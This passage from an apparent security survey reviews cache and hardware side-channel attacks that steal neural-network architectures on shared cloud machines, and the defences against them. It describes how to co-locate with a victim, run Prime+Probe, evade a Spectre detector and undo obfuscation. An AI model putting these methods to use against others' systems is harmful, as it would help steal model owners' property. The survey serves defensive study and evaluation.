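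*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) first showed that it was practical for an attacker to share a physical machine with a target on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. A virtual machine's internal network address revealed its size and its zone, a section of the cloud with its own infrastructure, so the attacker could request a machine of the same size in the same zone. Two virtual machines on one physical machine also shared the first step of their network route, so the attacker could quickly check whether the attempt had worked.

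In a brute-force test on EC2, researchers started 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days and ended up sharing physical machines with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%. Targeting a particular victim was easier if the attacker knew when it had started, because EC2 tended to put virtual machines started around the same time on the same small group of physical machines. When the researchers started 20 virtual machines about five minutes after the victim, at least one shared its physical machine in 12 of 30 attempts. Each attempt cost about $2 at the time, when a virtual machine cost 10 cents per hour. Once they shared a machine with the victim, the researchers demonstrated only coarse measurements, such as how busy the cache was.

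Providers later separated their customers' internal networks, which defeated the network tests, but *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that an attacker could instead detect a shared machine from competition for its hardware. Co-location was still cheap on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

#### Serverless platforms

On a serverless platform, the customer uploads code, and the provider starts and stops copies of it as requests arrive. The customer has even less control over where the code runs, but can easily make the provider start hundreds of copies.

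Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied placement on Google's Cloud Run. To tell physical machines apart, they used the processor's timestamp counter, which starts at zero when the machine boots and ticks at a fixed rate:

boot time = current time − counter reading ÷ ticks per second

If the counter ticks two billion times per second and reads 1.728 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the machine booted ten days ago. Two copies that run on the same type of processor and calculate the same boot time are probably on the same machine.

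Cloud Run starts each account's programs on a preferred group of machines, and the groups differ between accounts. When the attacker simply started 4,800 copies, none of them therefore landed on the victim's machines in four of six combinations of data centre and victim account. But Cloud Run spreads a service's copies over additional machines when the service is in heavy demand. The attacker created this demand for each of six services by starting 800 copies six times, ten minutes apart.

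This cost between $23 and $27 per data centre. The attacker occupied 904 machines at once in the largest data centre, which had at least 1,702. Across three data centres, the attacker shared a machine with 61% to 100% of the victim's copies, and always with at least one. The range was 41% to 97% in Cloud Run's newer environment, which runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine.

Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, had similar success on Microsoft's Azure Functions. Their attacker created 64 small applications and sent each a burst of requests. All five attempts reached the victim, and each covered 230 machines on average. The whole Azure study cost less than $25.

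In both studies, the victim helped confirm the result. On Azure, attacker and victim ran the same program for identifying machines, and on Cloud Run they exchanged signals through the shared hardware. A real attacker would have to find the victim among hundreds of machines unaided, perhaps by sending it requests and looking for matching bursts of cache activity. Providers also limit new accounts, in some cases to ten copies per service, until the accounts have months of regular use. The success rates apply to a determined attacker with an established account, and do not measure how often a model actually shares a processor with an attacker.

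### From a desktop to a cloud server

An attacker who shares a machine with the model still has to carry out the attack. Liu and Srivastava tested GANRED on a desktop processor, which differs in several ways from the processors in typical cloud servers.

| | GANRED's test machine | Common Cloud Run server |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel i7-7700, 4 cores | Intel Xeon Platinum 8173M |
| Last-level cache | 8 MB | 38.5 MB in 28 slices |
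| Cache sets | 8,192 | 57,344 |
| Last level holds everything in the private caches | Yes | No |
| Other customers' programs | None reported | 11.5 accesses per set per millisecond |

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, who also studied placement on Cloud Run, carried out a complete Prime+Probe attack there. Their victim was an outdated encryption program that created digital signatures and had a known weakness.

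The attacker first has to find eviction sets quickly, without large memory pages. On this processor, the address bits that determine a line's set in the level-2 cache also help determine its last-level set. Lines in different level-2 sets therefore cannot share a last-level set. The attacker finds lines that compete with a target line in the small level-2 cache and discards the rest, which raises the proportion of useful lines from one in 896 to one in 56.

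The attacker then uses a binary search to find the useful lines. They read the first half of the list and check whether the target is still in the cache. If it has been evicted, they try a shorter stretch, and otherwise a longer one, until they find the line that completes the eviction. They set this line aside and repeat the search until they have enough lines to fill the set. Because the method relies on timing, it works even when a virtual machine hides the physical addresses.

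The attacker also had to contend with noise from other programs, which used each cache set about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory server. There was nearly as much noise between three and five in the morning. To miss fewer of the victim's accesses, the attacker read all the lines of a set in parallel instead of one after another. Refilling a set then took about 1,100 cycles, compared with 2,800 to 6,000 for earlier methods.

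The attacker used frequency analysis to find the target set. This worked because the encryption program's main loop used that set about every 4,850 cycles, or about 410,000 times per second on a 2 GHz processor, while other programs' accesses had no such regular pattern.

The researchers tried this on 52 pairs of containers that already shared a machine and found a signal in 47. They recovered a median of 81% of the bits of the temporary secret number used to create each signature. Once the containers shared a machine, the attack took 19 seconds on average.

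#### What carries over to neural networks

The fast search for eviction sets would help anyone using Prime+Probe on these servers. The frequency analysis might help DeepCache, which looks for repeating patterns within a layer, but it is less useful to GANRED, which compares the whole trace from start to finish. The attack on Cloud Run also relied on knowledge of the encryption library's layout in memory, which GANRED's attacker does not have.

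A larger cache also weakens GANRED's signal. The weights and output of the VGG-16 layer from the earlier sections fill 68,608 cache lines, or about eight per set on the desktop but only 1.2 on the server. If the layer runs for 20 milliseconds, other customers' programs add about 230 accesses to the same set. The victim would make more than 1.2 accesses per set, because it has to refetch some data that its private caches evict, but the other programs' accesses could still hide them. An attacker might compensate by watching many sets and adding up the results, but Liu and Srivastava did not test this.

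The attacker needs to share a processor with the victim only while recording it, and fifty runs of a tenth of a second take five seconds. That is well within the limits of cloud platforms. Cloud Run ends a request after an hour at most, and some other platforms do so after 10 to 15 minutes. GANRED's search takes about 31 hours under the assumptions used earlier, but the attacker can test candidates later on another machine with the same processor and software. The background noise will be different there, which makes this harder. DeepCache avoids most of this problem because it searches a database of layers instead of running new candidates.

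Together, the cloud experiments managed to share a processor with the target and overcame the larger cache and much of the noise. They did this for a short, repetitive calculation in a known program, and none of them recovered a neural network's architecture.

#### Customers who never share a cache

Some cloud customers share a machine but not its last-level cache. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that virtual machines of different customers never use the same core at the same time and never share memory pages. This rules out Flush+Reload between them. It also rules out attacks through the level-1 cache, because AWS clears a core's state before giving it to another customer.

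Smaller virtual machines can still share the last-level cache, although AWS says that they do not share its lines simultaneously. That doesn't prevent Prime+Probe, which detects when one program's data replaces another's in the cache. But a customer who rents half of a typical two-processor Intel server gets a whole processor, including its cache. Owners of large models are more likely to rent a virtual machine of that size, so their models have some protection even on CPUs.

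Cloud companies also remain sceptical that attackers can, in practice, both reach the victim's machine and overcome the noise, according to *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025).

### How models run in 2026

In 2018, Yan and colleagues described CPU inference as the norm. It is still used, and the DeepCache team reported in 2024 that companies such as Amazon and Meta compile networks for Intel CPUs. But the most valuable models are now large language models, whose arithmetic runs mostly on graphics processors or similar chips.

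Their size explains why. Nikolić's estimate for GPT-4.1, the lower of the two in the previous section, was 122 billion weights, which take up 244 GB at two bytes each. That is more than three times the memory of an 80 GB NVIDIA H100, so the provider has to divide such a model among several chips, each of which may hold only part of every layer. An attacker who could observe one chip would see a fraction of the work, and a provider that fills whole servers with its own model leaves no room for another customer's program.

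The CPU in such a server still gives the graphics processors their instructions, so Hong and colleagues argued that DeepRecon could work even when the arithmetic runs elsewhere. Current software weakens this argument because it can record a long sequence of operations once and then start it with a single command. The CPU no longer has to call a separate function for every layer each time the model runs.

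Batching makes the traces harder to compare. Yan and colleagues could easily recognise a batch in the image classifiers they attacked, because the library repeated each convolution's matrix multiplication once for every picture. A language-model server may add new requests to a batch while others are in progress. The amount of work then depends on the architecture, how many people are using the service and how much text each has sent.

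Sharing a graphics processor would bring an attacker closer to the model's computations. Some clouds sell fractions of a graphics processor, which suits small models. The experiments described earlier on shared graphics processors and their links apply to some of these arrangements. An owner whose model needs several whole processors has little reason to share them.

### Deployments that still fit the threat model

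Small models on shared CPUs are the clearest remaining target in the cloud. Shao and colleagues compared prices for a service with 30 million requests a year, each taking a fifth of a second on one core. The service would cost about $17 a month on Amazon's serverless platform and at least $323 on a dedicated Amazon machine. On Microsoft's cloud, the figures were $33 and $444. The service would keep a single core busy only 19% of the time, so most of a dedicated machine would be idle.

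A modest image classifier or fraud detector could have a workload like this, and its owner would have good reason to choose the shared machine. If the model also accepts requests from the public, the attacker can run it at will, as DeepCache requires. The attacker would still have to know or guess the framework or compiler.

Shared research servers match GANRED's conditions more closely. Several people log in to the same computer, so co-location is automatic. They often use the same framework and may stay for weeks, and at night the machine may be nearly as idle as a laboratory desktop. The likely attacker is a colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's password, and either may have easier options, such as reading an unprotected model file. Researchers also tend to run their larger networks on graphics processors, so a cache attack would mostly reach the smaller ones.

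Edge devices, such as phones, cameras and office computers, run models close to the user. In DeepRecon's example, a malicious browser extension runs beside an anti-virus program on the user's own device, so the attacker doesn't need a cloud scheduler to place them on the same machine. But if anyone can download the product, the attacker can get their own copy and take it apart, which is usually easier than inferring the layers from a cache. A cache attack makes more sense when the attacker can't buy the device that runs the model, such as a custom system in a factory, but can get an unprivileged program onto it.

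### Is the architecture still worth stealing?

Many developers now publish their architectures, often together with the weights. An attacker who wants a good design can download one instead of renting 4,800 containers to steal one. Language models have also become more alike, and a few numbers describe most of a typical model's architecture. A model's advantage over others may come mostly from its training data, training methods and weights, which a list of layers doesn't reveal.

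This argument is strongest for companies that use a public design such as ResNet. Identifying the design may help an attacker make adversarial inputs, but the attacker could also try substitute models from the few most popular families.

Some companies still treat architectural details as confidential. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold the widths of two models, although a width alone reveals no weights. The API changes that followed their attack are weaker evidence of this, because they also protected weights.

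A secret design can also take a lot of work to find. The search that produced ProxylessNAS-CPU took 200 hours on graphics processors, and some earlier searches took tens of thousands. Companies have reason to design networks for CPUs and small devices, where a faster architecture directly reduces costs. Keeping a malware detector's design secret has a separate benefit, which is that the detector is harder to evade.

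Models with secret architectures seldom run on processors that an attacker can share. The most closely guarded architectures belong to large models on dedicated accelerators, while many of the models on shared CPUs use public designs. The attack is most useful against a specialised network that its owner designed in-house, keeps secret and runs cheaply on shared machines. Such networks surely exist, but nobody knows how many. They are also the networks most likely to contain layers missing from GANRED's list or DeepCache's database.

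### No documented thefts

There is no publicly documented case of anyone outside research stealing a neural network's architecture through a shared cache. Cloud providers have acted on other leaks between customers. According to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), Google paid researchers more than $150,000 for an attack called L1TF Reloaded, and Google and Amazon changed their virtual machine software to block it. L1TF Reloaded was also a demonstration by researchers, and it did not involve stealing a model.

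A more recent case shows that a lack of alarms can mean little. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs thousands of customers' programs inside a single process. They used Spectre, which makes a processor briefly read data that the attacking program should not see. Working with Cloudflare, they placed an attacking program beside their own victim program on the live service and read a login token at up to 12 bits per second.

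Cloudflare's existing system for detecting Spectre attacks looks for suspicious patterns in the processor's performance counters. The attack's network traffic disguised those patterns, and the attacker obtained the data before the system could isolate the program. Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though such a search can miss an attack designed to hide its traces.

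Spectre would also steal an architecture more directly than timing the cache, since it reads the victim's memory. A 2-kilobyte file describing the layers would take about 23 minutes to read at 12 bits per second. The researchers did not try this, and the flaw they used can no longer be exploited on the service.

Prime+Probe is even harder to notice afterwards. The attacker reads only their own memory, and nothing disappears from the victim's machine. If a rival later releases a network with the same layers, the owner may be unable to tell theft from independent design. If each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty thefts all stayed secret. If each had a 50% chance, at least one of just five thefts would probably have become public.

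The chance of detecting such a theft is unknown, so the absence of known cases doesn't rule out occasional theft. It is stronger evidence against frequent, careless attacks, which would have given investigators many chances to catch someone. These attacks may also be rare because a thief who wants a valuable model would usually prefer to steal all of it, including the weights, with a stolen password or an insider's help.

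## Which defences remove which of the attacker's assumptions?

A defence against an attack on a shared machine works only if it removes a condition that the attacker needs. Some of the easiest defences to adopt therefore stop DeepRecon but have no effect on GANRED. In the table below, entries with numbers come from published tests or calculations, and the others follow from how each attack works.

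| Defence | What the attacker loses | DeepRecon | Cache Telepathy with Prime+Probe | GANRED and DeepCache | Energy readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared pages | Shared memory | Stops it | Makes it harder | No effect | No effect |
| Library that outsiders can neither read nor run | Code access and a way to test candidates | Stops it | Stops it | Stops them | Makes training harder |
| Query limits | Free use of the prediction API | No effect | No effect | No effect on GANRED, may slow DeepCache | May slow the attack |
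| Dedicated machine | Co-location | Stops it | Stops it | Stops them | Stops the attack |
| Partitioned cache | Competition for cache space | Depends on page sharing | Stops it if complete | Stops them if complete | No effect |
| Randomised cache | Fixed cache sets | No effect | Makes it harder | Makes them harder | No effect |
| Restricted readings | Energy counters | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops the attack |
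| Decoy network | A clean trace | 3 errors become 1,282 to 2,211 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Random order of arithmetic | A known order of work | Untested | 16 candidates become 4.2 million | Untested | Untested |
| Hardware enclave | Readable memory | Stops it | Makes it harder | No effect | May add noise |

### Defences that leave Prime+Probe working

Turning off page sharing prevents Flush+Reload between customers and requires only some extra memory. Liu and colleagues state in their survey that both DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy become impossible without shared libraries. This is probably too strong for the Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy, because an attacker could still search for the right cache sets. The defence does not affect GANRED, which never used shared pages.

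Keeping the library's code secret does not stop GANRED as long as the attacker can run the library. The owner can remove that ability only by writing and maintaining software that nobody else can use, which is expensive. Compiling the model with a public compiler is not enough, because DeepCache's attacker can run the same compiler.

Query limits work well against attacks that rely on the model's answers. Measuring the width of one OpenAI model required up to 40 million queries, which would take 76 years at one query per minute. But Hong and colleagues designed DeepRecon for an attacker who sends no queries, and GANRED's attacker waits for other people to use the model. Even an attacker who had to start every run could make 50 recordings in under an hour at that rate.

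### Keeping the attacker out of the cache

An owner who rents a whole machine no longer shares it with strangers. For the small service in the price comparison by Shao and colleagues, a dedicated Amazon machine cost at least 19 times as much as the shared platform, but an owner whose model is busy enough to fill several machines already pays nothing extra. A dedicated machine does not help if the attacker gets a program onto it, as with the malicious browser extension in DeepRecon's scenario.

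#### Partitioning

A provider can also let customers share a processor but divide its cache, for example by reserving some slots in every set. In the 8 MB cache from the first section, each set has 16 slots, so reserving eight for the model gives it 4 MB. The attacker can then fill only the other eight and never sees the model push the attacker's data out of them.

The model loses half of its cache in exchange. The weights and output of the example VGG-16 layer take up about 4.4 MB, so they fit in the whole cache but not in half of it. Whatever doesn't fit has to come from main memory, which is much slower.

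Page colouring achieves a similar division in software. The operating system decides which physical pages each program gets, and in this cache the page determines seven of the 13 bits that select the set. This sorts pages into 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 groups, or colours, and pages of different colours never share a set. Giving the model 32 colours reserves 2 MB of cache for it, but also reserves exactly a quarter of main memory, however much it needs. The system also can't use 2 MB pages, because each one covers every set.

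In 2018, Hong and colleagues wrote that defences of this kind were not widely deployed, or remained optional, because they slow programs down. Dividing only the last-level cache would also not be enough on newer Intel servers, because attackers there fill the snoop filter, the shared directory of lines in the private caches.

#### Randomisation and noise

A randomised cache uses a secret formula to assign addresses to sets, so the attacker can no longer calculate which addresses share a set. But Prime+Probe attackers already find eviction sets by trial and error. The processor therefore has to change the formula before attackers find one, and each change requires moving or discarding cached data.

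A randomised cache has difficulty stopping GANRED because the attacker needs only one eviction set, and any set will do. On a conventional server cache, the fastest method took about 2.5 milliseconds to find each eviction set. The search would take longer in a randomised cache, but GANRED's attacker would have to succeed only once each time the formula that maps addresses to sets changes. An attacker could also skip the search, fill a large part of the cache, and count how many lines are evicted. This measures the model's total memory use over time, which gives much the same information as GANRED's trace.

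Another defence makes the measurements unreliable. *Guard Cache* (Mosquera, Kavi and colleagues, 2023) proposes hardware that uses a small extra cache to create false hits and random evictions to create false misses. This would disrupt an attacker who has to interpret a single event. However, GANRED's attacker averages 50 runs, and the candidate models run on the same hardware as the victim, so their traces would contain the same average amount of noise. The attacker would probably need more runs, but the correct candidate could still match.

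#### Clocks and alarms

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two further families of defences. The first limits how often programs can read the clock or makes the clock less precise. Even with a clock that ticks only once per microsecond, about 30 extra misses on a 3 GHz processor delay the attacker by one tick. An attacker who needs only the network's overall activity could therefore time the probing of many sets as a group. Precise clocks also have many legitimate uses, so the restriction affects other customers.

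The second family of defences is meant to detect an attack in progress. SpyDetector uses performance counters to measure how much each process competes for shared hardware, and warns when competition is unusually strong. CacheShield monitors the victim's own cache misses and running time. After an alarm, the system can clear the cache or move a program to another machine.

Detection can be fast and accurate. On Amazon's Fargate service, one detector that customers can run themselves caught at least 98.6% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.83%. On a test system, it slowed programs by at most 2.5%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.83%, a detector making one decision per second could raise about 30 false alarms an hour. An attacker may also disguise the pattern a detector looks for, as Schwarzl and colleagues did to get past Cloudflare's detector.

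### Restricting energy and performance readings

Blocking access to a reading doesn't slow programs down, but developers lose a useful tool for measuring or tuning their programs. Linux and Docker have already closed the energy counters to ordinary users, which removes DeepTheft's main signal. Clock speed is harder to hide, because an attacker can estimate it by timing their own work.

The restriction also has to be in a part of the system that the attacker does not control. A cloud customer can usually replace the driver in their own virtual machine, as the attacker did in *Leaky DNN*, so the provider has to block such readings from outside the virtual machine.

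A system that cannot hide a signal can try to distort it. Many attackers use a neural network to interpret their traces, and small, chosen changes to the network's input can make it give a wrong answer. Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2024) point out that two earlier defences of this kind needed the complete trace to calculate the changes, so the information had already leaked by then. They argue that a real defence has to generate its changes while the program runs. This might work against DeepTheft or DeepCache. GANRED compares traces with a fixed formula, so it has no trained network to fool.

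### Changing the computation

An owner who cannot change the hardware can change the model's software so that its trace no longer matches its architecture. Hong and colleagues tested two such defences against DeepRecon. In the first, they trained a tiny decoy network on the same machine while ResNet50 ran. DeepRecon detects function calls but not which program made them, so it counted the decoy's operations too. In the second, they added layers to three of ResNet50's 16 blocks.

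| Defence | Convolutions observed (true: 53) | ReLUs (true: 49) | Merges (true: 16) | Total errors | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16 | 2.9 | 17.88 s |
| Decoy with one convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.79 s |
| Decoy with a convolution and a ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.85 s |
| Decoy with two of each and a merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.26 s |
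| Extra layers | 64.8 | 57.0 | 20.3 | 29 | 24.03 s |

The decoys made the model 33% to 47% slower. The extra layers slowed it about as much as the smallest decoy did and caused far fewer errors.

The total number of errors overstates how well the first decoy works, because the decoy left the ReLU count almost correct. Hong and colleagues had found that count the most useful for telling the 13 networks apart. An owner would therefore need a decoy that disturbs all the informative counts. Hong and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows what the decoy looks like and tries to subtract it.

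#### Mixing up the order of the arithmetic

Telepathic Headache, a defence against Cache Telepathy, changes the matrix multiplication. It starts computing parts of a layer as soon as their inputs are ready, so the work of different layers overlaps, and it adds randomness to the order of the work. Its designers calculate that an attacker would be left with 2<sup>22</sup> (about 4.2 million) candidates for VGG-16 instead of 16. At the price Yan and colleagues assumed, which comes to $144 per candidate, training them all would cost about $604 million instead of about $2,300.

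Liu and colleagues, two of whom designed GANRED, say in their survey that this approach cannot stop GANRED because it applies only to one matrix algorithm. They cite no test. GANRED's attacker does run candidates on the same modified library, so the random order would affect both traces in the same way on average. But the argument that a correct partial candidate should match depends on each layer finishing before the next begins. If the victim starts its third layer during its second, a candidate with only two layers would stop matching early. The defence might therefore hinder GANRED's layer-by-layer search.

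#### Shuffling memory

*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, 2019) considers a stronger observer, who sees the address and time of every access to main memory and whether it is a read or a write. This observer can easily find the boundary between two layers. The first layer writes its output to memory and the second begins by reading it, so the first read of a newly written address marks the boundary. Counting the addresses on each side gives the sizes of the layers.

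They combine three measures to hide the boundaries:

1. **Oblivious shuffling.** Near each boundary, the processor moves up to 512 numbers to new places in memory in a secret order. It encrypts them again as it does so, and makes the same sequence of accesses whatever the order is, so the observer learns nothing about where each number went.
2. **Randomised addresses.** The compiler scatters the network's data through memory once, before the network runs, so that neighbouring numbers no longer have neighbouring addresses.
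3. **Dummy accesses.** The processor also reads and writes shuffled addresses that it does not need, so that the observer learns only an upper limit on the real number of accesses.

In a simulation with four networks of four to eight layers, an observer could narrow the architecture to between one and eight possibilities when none of these three measures was used. With all three, the number of possibilities rose by many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the limit on shuffled addresses multiplied it again. Shuffling up to 64 addresses per boundary added 4.5% more memory accesses on average. Shuffling up to 512 added 39% on average, and 88% for one of the smaller networks.

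These figures are access counts, not running times. Scattering the data would probably slow the network further on an ordinary processor, because a cache line holds sixteen 4-byte numbers and the program would often need only one of them.

The method would also do little to hide a network from GANRED, which measures the amount of memory activity over time. The VGG-16 layer's weights and output contain about 1.1 million numbers. Shuffling 512 of them hides the exact boundary but hardly changes how long the layer runs.

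Oblivious RAM gives a stronger guarantee by disguising every access, but the extra work grows with the size of the memory. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) puts the running time at about ten times normal. In a simulation against DeepCache, one version of oblivious RAM hid the layers but needed at least six times as many cache accesses.

A lower-overhead defence is for the program to touch every cache set it would not otherwise use. DeepCache records only whether the victim used a set, so every set would appear active. GANRED counts how many lines the victim pushed out of one set, so it could still distinguish one line from ten.

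### Undoing the disguise

An attacker who has the same defence tool as the owner can study what it does. *NeurObfuscator* (2021) introduced a tool that disguises a network's layers without changing its answers, and Ahmadi and colleagues trained a model to reverse it. The tool uses three kinds of change:

- It splits a layer into smaller ones and joins their outputs. For example, two layers with 128 filters each replace one with 256.
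- It adds a side path with a convolution whose weights are all zero, so the path contributes nothing to the result.
- It inserts a layer that passes its input on unchanged.

An automatic search chooses the combination that confuses an attacker most within the owner's limit on running time. The search tends to make similar choices for similar networks, and NeuroUnlock exploits this regularity.

NeuroUnlock first reads the disguised layers from a graphics processor's trace, using the same approach as DeepSniffer. A second model then translates the disguised sequence into the original. Ahmadi and colleagues trained the second model on random networks for which they had both the disguised and original versions.

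The error is the number of corrections needed divided by the true number of layers, so an error of 0.2 means one correction for every five layers. The researchers also designed a random defence, ReDLock, which applies each kind of change to each layer with a probability of 50%. It creates 20 disguised versions of the network this way and keeps the one on which the ordinary attack is least accurate.

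| | NeurObfuscator | ReDLock |
|---|---|---|
| Error before NeuroUnlock, 200 random networks | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Error after NeuroUnlock, 200 random networks | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average running time compared with the original | 1.37 times | 2 times |
| Success of adversarial inputs before NeuroUnlock | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Success of adversarial inputs after NeuroUnlock | 75% | 40% |

Randomness helps, but it doubles the running time. It also falls short of the error the researchers say is needed to stop such attacks safely, which is close to 1 or higher. Adding noise is weaker still. In a test they cite, random noise of 5% to 30% raised DeepSniffer's error only from 0.08 to 0.16.

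The last two rows make the disguise look more effective against adversarial inputs than it is. The victim there was a VGG-11 network, and inputs made with a public ResNet-34 fooled it 88% of the time. An attacker who ignored the trace and downloaded ResNet-34 would have done better than one who used NeuroUnlock.

NeuroUnlock also needs much more than an ordinary user has, namely privileged access to the graphics processor's performance counters and a copy of the obfuscation tool. But the regularity it exploits does not depend on those counters, so an owner should not rely on fixed obfuscation against attackers who can take other measurements.

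Compiler optimisation also disguises a network's architecture, though less strongly. Mindgard reports that 500 rounds of automatic tuning lowered the accuracy of a DeepSniffer-style attack by up to about 43%.

### Why an enclave does not hide the access pattern

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, protects a program from the operating system of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's data before writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back. Intel's SGX protects a single program, and AMD's SEV protects a whole virtual machine.

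Encryption changes the contents of memory but not the addresses. If a layer reads the same weight twice, the processor accesses the same address and the same cache set both times. A GANRED attacker never reads the victim's data, so encrypting it does not change the trace. Flush+Reload does fail against an enclave, because the enclave does not share its private pages.

#### What TrEEStealer shows

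Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, stole decision trees from both SGX and SEV. A decision tree asks a series of questions about an input, such as whether a patient's age is above 40, and takes the left or right branch according to each answer. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends an input through the prediction API.
2. While the enclave processes it, the attacker observes which branch the program takes at each question.
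3. The attacker changes the input a little at a time to find out which feature each question tests and at what value the branch changes.
4. The attacker repeats this until they have explored every path.

For ten trees with up to 469 nodes, the reconstructed tree always gave the same answers as the original on the test data. This took between 55 and 20,632 queries. An older attack that used only the model's answers matched the original this closely for just one of the ten trees.

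On SGX, the attacker observes branches by reading the record of recent jumps that the processor keeps to predict future ones. The record has 194 entries, and the enclave's exit routine fills 103 of them. In one of the libraries, each question in a tree uses nine of the remaining entries, so the attack can recover trees up to 11 levels deep. On SEV, the attacker interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction and checks the performance counters to see whether that instruction caused a jump.

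The results also depend on how the owner compiled the program. The SGX attack on the OpenCV library worked only with debug builds, which companies would not normally use. On SEV, one of the release builds was vulnerable too.

TrEEStealer assumes a far more powerful attacker than GANRED does. This attacker controls the operating system in the SGX attack and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) in the SEV attack. In a cloud, that means the provider or someone who has broken into the provider's systems. Another customer cannot interrupt the victim after each instruction or change the tables that map its memory. The attack therefore shows that an enclave can leak its model to the party it is supposed to exclude, but not that an ordinary user can steal a model from an enclave.

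#### Neural networks in enclaves

A decision tree leaks its contents because its execution path depends on the learned values. A typical neural network runs the same layers for every input, so its path reveals the architecture but usually not the weights. However, *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from networks in enclaves by exploiting activation functions whose code takes different paths for different numbers. The attack requires many queries and the same kind of control over the operating system.

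Sander and colleagues recommend rewriting the software so that its branches and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. This would stop both attacks, but it would not hide a neural network's architecture, because a convolution with 256 filters still does twice as much work as one with 128, even if no branch or memory access depends on the weights.

To hide that difference, the owner would have to make different architectures do the same amount of work. The small example network from the first section takes 526,336 multiplications. Padding it to match the single VGG-16 layer would take about 925 million, more than 1,700 times as many. Padding is practical only when the architectures the owner wants to disguise are already similar in size.

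### What chip makers and cloud providers offer

Recent processors include some defences against attackers who control the operating system. On newer Intel chips, an enclave can turn on AEX-Notify, which stops an attacker from running the enclave one instruction at a time. But according to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, the attacker can still learn which memory pages the enclave uses. AMD's SecureTSC gives a protected virtual machine a trustworthy clock, which it can use to detect unusually frequent interruptions. AMD has also proposed a way to hide a virtual machine's performance counters from the hypervisor, but Sander and colleagues write that it is not yet widely available.

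None of these features prevents ordinary competition for the last-level cache. Amazon's published commitments do not prevent it either, as they still allow different customers' smaller virtual machines to share that cache.

Some graphics processors also support confidential computing and encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU. This protects the weights and the users' inputs in transit, but it does not by itself hide the timing and size of transfers, which DeepSniffer's attacker used to infer layers. A separate hardware partition is more relevant against an attacker who rents time on the same graphics processor, because it removes the shared caches and time slices that the attacker would measure.
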